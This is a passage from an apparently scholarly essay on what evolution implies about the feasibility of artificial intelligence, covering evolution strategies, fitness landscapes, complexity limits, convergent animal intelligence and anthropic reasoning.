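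An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm that tries to recover those slopes from scores alone. It makes N copies of a model, changes all the parameters of each copy at random, and scores the copies. Then it moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, give the update as

θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙ εₙ

Here θ is the list of the model's parameters, and εₙ is the list of random numbers for copy n. The program scores each copy with its parameters set to θ_old + σεₙ, where σ controls the size of the changes. The value r̂ₙ is copy n's score, adjusted to be positive if the copy did better than average and negative if it did worse. The sum therefore adds the good changes and subtracts the bad ones. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step.

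The earlier toy network had one parameter, set to 3, and turned an input of 2 into 6 when the right answer was 10. We can make two copies of it, with ε equal to +1 and −1 and σ equal to 0.1. The first copy has the parameter 3.1 and outputs 6.2, for a squared error of 14.44. The second has 2.9 and outputs 5.8, for a squared error of 17.64. Their adjusted scores are +1 and −1, so the average of r̂ε is ((+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1))/2 = 1. With α at 0.1, the parameter rises to 3.1, which is a move in the right direction made without calculating a slope.

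This becomes harder with many parameters, because every copy changes all of them at once and gets only one score. If a copy does well, the formula credits every change in it, including those that did nothing or did harm. Averaging over enough copies cancels these errors. For small changes to a model with d parameters, tested with N copies, the random part of the estimate is about √(d/N) times as large as the true slope. The two are about equal with 1,000 parameters and 1,000 copies, but the random part is nearly 6,000 times larger with a billion parameters and 30 copies. A program can still make progress by taking very small steps, so that the errors cancel over time, but it then needs far more trials than gradient descent.

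But the search can be easier than the number of parameters suggests. Suppose a model has a million parameters, but its score on some task depends on only ten combinations of them. Random movement in all the other directions doesn't change the score, so most of the noise is harmless. The difficulty then depends on the effective dimension, which is ten here, and a few dozen copies may be enough. This would help explain how researchers fine-tuned language models using an evolution strategy with a population of 30, although Hayes and colleagues note that people had long assumed it took thousands. Those models had already been pretrained by gradient descent, so the search started close to a good solution.

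Selection has the advantage of needing only a score. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and someone has to choose the network whose parameters it adjusts. Mutation and selection can also change the number of units, how they connect and how they learn. But gradient descent needs a path of improvements as much as selection does. If only a perfect network scored above zero, the slope would be zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent would have no direction to follow.

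### Obstacles on the way up

Biologists picture the possible genomes as a landscape, in which neighbouring points differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. A population climbs when a beneficial mutation spreads through it. In the 100-bit example with partial credit, the landscape is a single smooth hill. In real genomes, the effect of one mutation often depends on others. Geneticists call this epistasis, and it makes the landscape uneven.

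*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Daniel Weinreich and colleagues on an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. Five mutations together turn a poor version of the enzyme into a very good one. Weinreich's team built and tested all 32 combinations of these mutations. The five can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. In the other 102, at least one step failed to improve resistance, so selection would not have favoured that step.

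Since the 1930s biologists have worried that populations get stuck on low peaks, where any one mutation lowers fitness. Some larger experiments are more encouraging. The measured landscape of another bacterial enzyme, dihydrofolate reductase, has many peaks, but essentially the same large set of genomes has uphill paths to all the high ones. Small experiments may overstate the problem, because a longer genome has more possible mutations and so more ways around an obstacle. Even in a model that assigns fitness at random to long genomes written in the four letters of DNA, about 53% of all genomes have uphill paths to the average peak.

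In some other models, each gene interacts with only a few others. This makes the landscape less rugged, but the same few interactions can block nearly every long uphill path. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone is a poor guide to whether a population can reach the high peaks. They also warn that even when a path exists, populations may not tend to take it. Mutation produces some forms far more often than others, and in simulations a common form can take over a population even when a rarer, fitter one is within reach.

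A population might also avoid getting stuck but take too long to reach a peak. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on K other genes. With K as small as 2, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, meaning that the number of steps multiplies each time the genome grows by a fixed amount. If a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, no evolutionary process could quickly reach even a local peak on all of these landscapes. In a later example by Kaznatcheev with 120 genes, a population that completed one improvement every second would need more time than has passed since the Big Bang.

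These results come from mathematically constructed landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues caution against applying them to nature, because nobody knows whether such landscapes are common there or occur at all, and the models leave out much of what happens in real populations. Some landscapes are also easy to climb. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that if the interactions that can turn a helpful mutation into a harmful one form a tree, with no loops, a population reaches a local peak in a small number of moves, whichever improvements it makes.

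A population can keep improving without reaching a fitness peak. On an exponentially long path it gets fitter at every step, and *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* connects such paths with open-ended evolution, in which adaptation continues indefinitely. Humans could therefore become intelligent without reaching a peak, as long as they got far enough up the slope.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to explain quantitatively what evolution can and cannot produce with given resources (Yampolskiy, 2018, *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*). He treats an organism as a rule that turns circumstances into responses, and its fitness as how often, on average, those responses match an ideal rule's. A class of rules is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any ideal rule in the class while the population, the number of generations and the amount of experience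 stay within a polynomial limit. Such a limit grows like n² or n³, where n is the number of circumstances that might matter, rather than doubling with each added circumstance.

Some simple rules pass this test. If the conditions are independent and equally likely to hold or not, "respond when all of these conditions are present" is evolvable, but parity rules, such as "respond when an odd number of these conditions are present", are not. A parity rule that includes one wrong condition agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. As with the perfect-match score, selection therefore can't distinguish a nearly right rule from a useless one. Yet a program given individual cases with their correct answers can find a parity rule quickly by solving equations. So some problems that are easy to solve from individual answers are practically impossible for a process that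 receives only an average score.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce human-like minds

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. If they are right, engineers cannot get general intelligence by training alone, however good their data.

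The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of situations paired with what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must not be negligible.

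The proof connects her task to a puzzle already known to be intractable. The solver receives example questions with yes-or-no answers and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must tell which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve the puzzle by running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since there is no fast way to solve the puzzle, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no such method.

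In the published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out that a method which learns human behaviour need not work on the examples in the puzzle. The proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any collection of examples that a computer could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is a very specific collection, in which people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

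He shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the proof implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would also apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above the midpoint, which is trivial.

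According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour and an allowance for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn from photographs easily because their structure suits images. Another possible repair assumes that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict, such as encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the written steps could go into the training data and make learning easier. Leaving out a secret key would make the task impossible, but for an uninteresting reason.

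Guerzhoy's objection to the proof seems decisive. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer a wider claim, that AI systems built in practice must fail even Ingenia's low standard, and they attribute any apparent success to undemanding tests. Language models are evidence against this claim, because they predict the next piece of human writing far better than chance in text they have never seen. Besides, Ingenia has to imitate people, while a system could have general intelligence without behaving as people do.

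The proof is a worst-case result, and so are Kaznatcheev's and most of Valiant's limits. Such a result shows that no method quickly solves every problem in a class, but particular problems in the class may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is a family of logic puzzles in which a set of conditions must all be made true together. As far as anyone knows, no method quickly solves every puzzle in the family, but those in which each condition mentions only two items are easy. The difficulty can also change during a search. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* describes problems that get harder as they grow, until a different type of solution takes over and the search becomes easier again. It also discusses whether the origin of complex cells followed this pattern.

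Evolution produced human intelligence, so no worst-case result can show that this was impossible. Such a result also cannot show whether the path was easy or evolution was extremely lucky, because either could be true even if the class of problems is hard in general.

Such results can still affect which explanations are plausible. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories that people think efficiently because evolution gave them mental shortcuts suited to their environment. It argues that several of these theories only move the difficulty from the brain to evolution, leaving evolution with a problem that no algorithm, random or otherwise, can reliably solve with reasonable resources. If brains solve the hard problems themselves, evolution has less to do, since it only has to select for general problem-solving abilities. General intelligence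 may then have been easier to evolve than a large collection of specialised skills.

Worst-case results also show that selection cannot find everything useful, even with a great deal of time. It must have found intelligence either by luck or because of features of that particular problem, such as the rewards for being slightly cleverer and the kinds of variation that genes and growing brains could produce. An engineer searching different designs with a different scoring rule cannot assume that those features will be present.

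## How many times intelligence evolved in animals

Whether Moravec was right that vertebrates and molluscs evolved intelligence independently depends partly on what "independently" means. Two lineages evolved an ability independently if both have it but their last common ancestor, the most recent species from which both descend, did not. Biologists call this convergent evolution. If both lineages inherited the ability from that ancestor, it is homologous. Brains rarely fossilise and behaviour leaves few traces, so biologists mostly have to infer what an ancestor could do from its living descendants.

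### Inherited parts and new designs

Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a light-sensitive sheet. Their last common ancestor probably had only a simple patch of light-sensitive cells, so the camera eye evolved separately in each. In an octopus the light-detecting cells face the incoming light, while in a human they face away from it and the nerve fibres run in front of them, which leaves a blind spot.

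But both animals detect light with proteins called opsins, and in both the gene PAX6 helps start the growth of an eye. They inherited opsins and PAX6 from the same ancestor. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse version of this gene in unusual places on the bodies of fruit flies, and the flies grew extra fly eyes there. The gene therefore starts the process without determining the eye's design. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes the origins of camera eyes as totally independent, which is fair for the whole organ but not for parts such as opsins.

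Independent evolution is a matter of degree, and the number of origins depends on what is counted. In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) count functions regardless of mechanism, which gives at least ten origins for image-forming vision. Intelligence is harder to count this way because it is less obvious whether an animal has it.

These are the lineages that researchers most often call intelligent:

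| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | About 7 million years ago for chimpanzees, 14 million for orangutans | Same plan as the human brain, roughly a third of the size |
| Whales and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | Hugely expanded cortex combined with some ancient features |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | About three times as many neurons as a human brain, nearly all of them in the cerebellum |
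| Crows and parrots | About 320 million years ago | No neocortex; much of the forebrain consists of clusters of neurons |
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | Over 550 million years ago | A central brain, but most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms |

### Apes, elephants and dolphins

Great apes add little to the count because they and humans probably inherited many of the same abilities, so they are useful mainly as a standard of comparison. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. The apes took suitable tools with them and brought them back more often than expected by chance, and some did so even after waiting overnight. In a control condition, apes got food just for bringing back the right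 tool, with no apparatus to use it on. They did this less often, which suggests that they had not simply learned to associate the tool with food.

Elephants separated from our lineage much earlier. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues (2011) gave pairs of Asian elephants a table of food that they could bring within reach only by pulling both ends of a rope together. If one elephant pulled alone, the rope slipped out. When the researchers released the second elephant late, the first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for it. The elephants might have learned only to pull whenever a partner was present, so the researchers also tested them with a partner who could not reach its end of the rope. In those tests they mostly gave up. One young elephant learned to stand on her end of the rope while her partner did all the pulling, which was easier for her.

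Louis Herman and colleagues (1984) tested whether the order of signs in an instruction mattered to a dolphin named Akeakamai. They taught her a language of gestures in which "person, surfboard, fetch" meant that she should take the surfboard to the person, while "surfboard, person, fetch" meant the reverse. She carried out many instructions she had never seen before, far more accurately than chance. The trainers wore opaque goggles so that their eyes could not give away the answer, and an observer who did not know the instruction recorded what she did.

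Apes, elephants and dolphins all inherited a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, from a small ancestor that lived about 100 million years ago. That ancestor had a tiny brain, and most of its descendants do not have unusually large ones. The three lineages therefore probably evolved high intelligence separately, but by enlarging the same inherited structure.

### Crows and parrots

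Birds are a better test because their brains have a different layout. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots, whose brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, match chimpanzees on cognitive tests. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams.

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave five ravens a version of the apes' planning task. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone tool into it. Later the researchers showed them the box with no tool nearby, then took the box away. An hour afterwards, in another place, each raven could choose one object from a tray that held the tool and several useless things. The box came back 15 minutes later. The ravens usually picked the tool and then used it to open the box. They also saved bottle caps they could exchange for food, succeeded when the wait was 17 hours, and often passed up a smaller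 piece of food they could have eaten at once.

Ravens prepared for tool use and bartering, although wild ravens do not barter or regularly use tools. They may have a specialised instinct for storing food, since they hide it for later, but that would not explain why they prepared for these tasks.

Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) tested whether kea, a New Zealand parrot, can judge probabilities. The birds learned that a black token earned food and an orange one did not. An experimenter then took one token from each of two transparent jars, hiding each in a closed fist, and the bird chose a fist. The kea preferred the fist that had been in the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens. They did this even when both jars held the same number of black tokens, so they were not just comparing those numbers.

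When a barrier stopped the experimenter from reaching the lower half of each jar, the kea judged the jars by the tokens above the barrier. They also took into account that one experimenter had earlier shown a preference for black tokens. This is some of the better evidence for general intelligence in an animal, because the birds combined what they knew about quantities, solid objects and people in one judgement.

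Crows and parrots last shared an ancestor about 60 million years ago. Nobody knows how intelligent that ancestor was, so intelligence could have evolved once for both groups or separately in each.

### Octopuses and cuttlefish

Episodic memory is the recollection of particular personal experiences. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, distinguish knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering the moment of learning it in a classroom. Because animals cannot report whether they relive the past, researchers test whether animals remember what happened, where and when, and call this "episodic-like" memory.

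Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson devised the best-known test in 1998. They let scrub jays hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer the worms, but some of these birds had learned that worms go bad after a few days. Those birds searched for worms if they returned after four hours, but for peanuts after 124 hours. The researchers removed all the food before the birds returned, so smell couldn't guide them. Jays that had never come across a rotten worm kept looking for worms after the long delay, so the switch to peanuts can't be explained by jays forgetting worms sooner than peanuts.

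Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea for 24 cuttlefish. Prawn was available at one place in the tank an hour after the animals had last fed, while live shrimp, which they preferred, was available at another place only after three hours. To choose well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. The researchers used new places each day so that a fixed routine would not work. The cuttlefish learned to go to the right place after each delay, and those near the end of their two-year lives did as well as the young ones.

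A 2011 experiment by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested how far an octopus's brain controls its arms, which contain most of its neurons and can do a good deal without the brain. Each octopus had to reach into a transparent maze with a single arm and find which of three compartments held food. A visual mark showed the right compartment, and the arm had to pass through air, so it could not follow the taste of food through the water. Most of the octopuses learned to steer the arm by sight.

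Cephalopods (octopuses, cuttlefish and squid) are the clearest case of intelligence evolving independently, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal. They may even have evolved a central nervous system separately. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that central nervous systems arose independently in chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, and in protostomes, which include insects and molluscs such as octopuses. That evidence is disputed, and both groups certainly inherited neurons from their common ancestor.

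Octopus genes, like octopus eyes, combine old parts with new designs. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) reports that the first octopus genome contained a huge expansion of the protocadherins, a gene family important for neuron development. Biologists had previously seen such an expansion only in vertebrates. Octopuses and vertebrates probably inherited a few of these genes, which then multiplied separately in each lineage.

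Cephalopods other than the nautilus also edit the temporary RNA copies of genes that their cells use as instructions for building proteins. They edit the copies of more than half of these genes, and no vertebrate is known to do this on the same scale. The edits change many proteins in the nervous system, so the animals can vary those proteins without changing their DNA.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

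In the early twentieth century, neuroanatomists assumed that birds acted mostly on reflex because they have no neocortex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that in the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) contains circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor.

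A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded the opposite, having found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates share. For years researchers were split between those who compared adult circuits and those who compared embryos.

Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 brought these approaches together. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied a circuit made up of three groups of neurons. The first group receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The second combines these signals, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Mammals, birds and reptiles all have versions of this circuit.

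The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, and then tracked where those neurons ended up. In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first. In the mouse neocortex, other neurons form before the ones that receive sensory signals, and the neurons that combine signals form last. The two circuits also come from different parts of the embryo. The part that produces the DVR in a bird mostly produces the amygdala and the smell-processing cortex in a mammal.

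The team also compared which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in chicks and mice, but excitatory neurons, which carry signals from one part of a circuit to the next, had mostly evolved into different types. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues at Heidelberg University found a similar division in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, which compares cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. They also found that excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had changed little.

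The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Inhibitory neurons again matched closely, but excitatory neurons ranged from rather similar to quite different. The best match was between neurons in a bird region called the mesopallium and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

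Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved the sensory circuit separately. Their conclusion relies on the assumption that an inherited circuit must also develop in the inherited way. They support this assumption with their earlier finding that the same cerebellar circuit develops in nearly the same order in mammals, birds and reptiles. But the way other inherited structures develop has changed while their adult form has stayed the same, so the cerebellum alone does not show that the assumption holds in general.

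Zaremba's team provided better support for the conclusion. They found that two regions of the bird brain that begin in different parts of the embryo come to use many of the same genes late in development. If neurons with different origins can become alike within one brain, the resemblance between a bird's circuits and a mammal's is weak evidence that both inherited them from a common ancestor.

Experts still interpret the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better. Geckos complicate the matter because they have one circuit that develops like the mammalian neocortex and another that develops like the bird's DVR.

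Birds and mammals probably inherited a pallium, their inhibitory neurons and some of the control DNA, then evolved much of the rest separately. Their circuits may be alike because few arrangements work. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated growing networks, adding neurons at the times they had measured in chicks and mice. The two networks developed similar patterns of activity despite their different schedules, but a simple simulation can only suggest why real circuits might be alike.

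None of these studies tested intelligence, and their subjects were chickens, mice and geckos, not the animals that made researchers rethink it. Geckos have the circuit too, so it isn't enough to make an animal plan like a raven. Even if Karten was right and the circuit is 320 million years old, the lizard-like animal that had it probably could not do what ravens and apes do. Those abilities would still have evolved separately, but from a more similar starting point. The dispute therefore matters more for how independently they evolved than for whether they evolved twice.

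Similarities that appeared later are more closely connected with intelligence. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that seem to have evolved separately in birds and mammals: many neurons in the regions that combine information, an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to those regions, and similar patterns of brain activity during working memory. The review suggests that complex thought may be difficult without them. Neat layers seem less important. According to *Conscious birds*, birds have them only in the parts of the pallium that process the senses.

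### Objections to the animal evidence

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that the same intelligence evolved several times. They argue that researchers take abilities from human psychology, such as planning or understanding other minds, and then look for lesser degrees of them in other species. People call crows "feathered apes", for example. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, explain that early researchers concentrated on primates because they wanted to find the roots of human intelligence.

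Barton and Barrett also complain that an experiment can be consistent with planning without ruling out other explanations. The raven study has this problem. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the ravens had often received food after using the tool, while the other objects on the tray had never led to a reward. The birds might have chosen the tool out of habit. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a learner that only builds up associations between objects, actions and rewards, and it chose the tool about as often as the ravens did. The raven experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of planning than it first appears.

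Lind's explanation would also change our view of what evolved repeatedly. Associative learning occurs in insects, sea slugs and vertebrates, so their common ancestor may have had it. If it explains most clever behaviour, crows, apes and octopuses may all have inherited the same ancient way of learning. They would then have separately evolved larger memories, sharper senses and better ways of handling objects, rather than a new kind of thinking.

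Barton and Barrett's main argument is that an animal's thinking can't be separated from its body. They are disputing the usual approach, in which researchers try to allow for differences in senses and limbs so that they can compare thinking alone. One of their examples is a study by Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues, who performed a conjuring trick for three species of monkey. The conjurer pretended to pass food from one hand to the other behind the fingers. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys usually fell for it, but marmosets, which don't have opposable thumbs, rarely did. How well a monkey predicted the movement seems to have depended on whether its own hand could make a similar one.

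An octopus has soft arms that can bend almost anywhere, and even an amputated arm keeps exploring. Barton and Barrett infer that an octopus and a primate may solve the same problem by very different processes. They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that varies between species and could be measured by brain size or neuron count. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, which supports this view.

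Defenders of the animal evidence can reply that better controls exclude some simple explanations. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) gave each ape experience with one of two barriers that looked the same from a distance, but one was opaque and the other was transparent from close up. The apes then watched a film in which an object moved while an actor stood behind such a barrier. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be, but the others did not. Both groups saw the same film, so the actor's movements can't explain the difference. The apes must have used their own experience to predict what somebody else would do.

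Researchers can also underestimate animals by giving them tests better suited to human bodies. Elephants had done badly when researchers gave them sticks to reach food. Preston Foerder and colleagues (2011) suspected that holding a stick in the trunk interferes with an elephant's sense of smell and touch. They hung food out of reach in the enclosure of a young elephant called Kandula and left sticks and a sturdy plastic cube nearby. He ignored the sticks, but eventually rolled the cube under the food and stood on it. When they took the cube away, he used a large tyre. This evidence comes from a single elephant, but it shows an ability that the stick tests had missed.

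Barton and Barrett seem right that similar behaviour doesn't prove similar thinking, but the argument from evolution requires only that selection repeatedly produced animals that can solve unfamiliar problems, however they do it. Barton and Barrett also accept that distantly related species can behave intelligently. So there is broad agreement that flexible learning and problem solving became much more advanced in several lineages, including at least one only distantly related to vertebrates.

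Human intelligence also includes language, and technology that improves as each generation builds on the last. Some animals have traditions. New Caledonian crows make tools, and humpback whales pass on changing songs. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzees could learn from a trained companion to solve a puzzle that none of them had solved without help in three months. But no animal tradition has built up to anything like a steam engine, and the gestures used with the dolphin Akeakamai came from people. General intelligence as broad as ours has evolved only in the human lineage, and we can infer little from a single case about how likely it was.

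## Whether the evolution of intelligence was likely or lucky

A single success is usually some evidence about the odds, but nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence on their own planet, because nobody would be there. Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect.

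Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. The fact that sonar evolved on Earth is reasonable evidence that it is not terribly hard to evolve. Humans could exist on a planet without sonar, and if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on such a planet. The fact that intelligence evolved here is much weaker evidence that it is easy to evolve, because we could not live on a planet without it.

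Shulman and Bostrom use the name Non-hard Intelligence for the possibility that small improvements lead to human-level minds on most planets with life. In the opposite case, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and small improvements don't lead to them, so only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces such minds. The observable universe probably has fewer than 10^25 stars, so under Hard Intelligence we should expect no civilisations unless the whole universe is vastly larger. Some cosmological theories describe an infinite universe, in which even an event this improbable happens somewhere.

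### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and know all this, but you can't see anyone else. Then you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

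The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Here that is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails your chance was only 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is now

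(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses in which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, making them even again.

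| | Chance of heads before you learn the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to planets. If your reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Under SSA alone, our existence therefore gives no reason to prefer Non-hard Intelligence to Hard Intelligence. Finding sonar on Earth, however, is evidence of how common sonar is. If it exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, finding it here favors the higher figure by a factor of a hundred.

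Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. That hypothesis predicts about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence does, so it becomes 10^1000 times as likely if the two were equally likely beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. The premise shared by both versions of the argument from evolution would then be close to certain without any evidence from animals.

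Many people think this argument draws its conclusion from too little evidence. Critics call the difficulty the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, after an imagined philosopher who is sure, without checking, that the universe is crowded because a crowded universe contains more observers. SIA also has the odd result that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Similarly, under SIA a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation becomes near certainty, because an advanced civilisation might simulate vast numbers of people with our experiences.

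But SSA has a problem too, because its answers depend on the reference class. If you count only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about the coin. SIA removes this problem. A larger reference class makes your situation a smaller fraction of the class, but SIA also gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers in the class, and the two effects cancel exactly.

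SIA favours theories on which many observers see what we see, an old planet and an apparently empty sky. It therefore does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because if intelligence appeared quickly almost everywhere, aliens might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve. Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that something must nearly always stop dead matter from giving rise to life that spreads through space. SIA favours theories that place this obstacle after intelligence evolves. For example, if interstellar travel is practically impossible, observers like us could be common without ever meeting.

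Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that avoids the bias towards crowded universes. They imagine a program that simulates a universe. If no beings arise, the program reports that. Otherwise, it picks one at random and reports that being's details, which are the evidence. A report of any being counts against theories on which the universe would probably have been empty, but a theory that predicts a trillion civilisations gets no advantage over one that predicts ten. Under this rule, our existence would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence if the universe were no bigger than the part we can observe, but not if it were infinite. It would not be evidence against odds of one in a trillion in either case.

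Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough, though they leave the formal theory for later. The dispute is still open, so it would be unwise to rest the premise on SIA. It is more useful to ask what evidence remains if SSA is right and our existence alone proves nothing.

### What crows and octopuses add

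Our existence guarantees that every ability needed for human intelligence evolved at least once, in our own ancestors. If one of those abilities also evolved separately outside the human line, for example in octopuses, that is evidence about how hard it was to evolve, because our existence does not guarantee that it would evolve again.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about how often worm-like animals with primitive nervous systems evolve the ability to learn as flexibly as an octopus. On the first, several lineages evolve this ability on most planets where such worms live. On the second, the chance that any lineage does so is one in a million per planet. We would find flexible learning among our own ancestors either way. But a separate origin in octopuses is likely on the first hypothesis and has a chance of about one in a million on the second, so finding one shifts the odds toward the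 first hypothesis by a factor of roughly a million.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that our confidence that intelligence was hard to evolve is the sum of our confidence in each way it might have been hard. Convergent evolution rules out some of these ways, so our overall confidence has to fall. How far it falls depends on what evolved separately. Some critics of the animal experiments suspect that octopuses and apes inherited the same simple kind of learning and later added only better memories and senses. If so, convergence is weaker evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve.

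Shulman draws three possible conclusions from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. A very unlikely step may instead separate humans from these animals. Or the common ancestor of humans and these animals may have had a nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to extend.

A lucky ancestor is hard to rule out because the luck could go unnoticed. Biologists know that distantly related animals evolved eyes using opsins and PAX6 inherited from a common ancestor, but they might not recognise an equally important part of the first nervous systems. Lineages can also share luck that has nothing to do with their bodies. Mammals and birds both spread after an asteroid impact killed off the other dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If clever mammals and birds could not have evolved without that impact, then elephants, ravens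 and humans all owe their intelligence to the same accident, though the impact is a less plausible explanation for the intelligence of octopuses.

This kind of luck matters to the argument from evolution only if engineers would need it too. They don't need a well-placed planet or an asteroid impact at the right time, but they may need whatever made early neurons so useful. Shulman and Bostrom note that even successful computer models of neurons might have subtle but important flaws.

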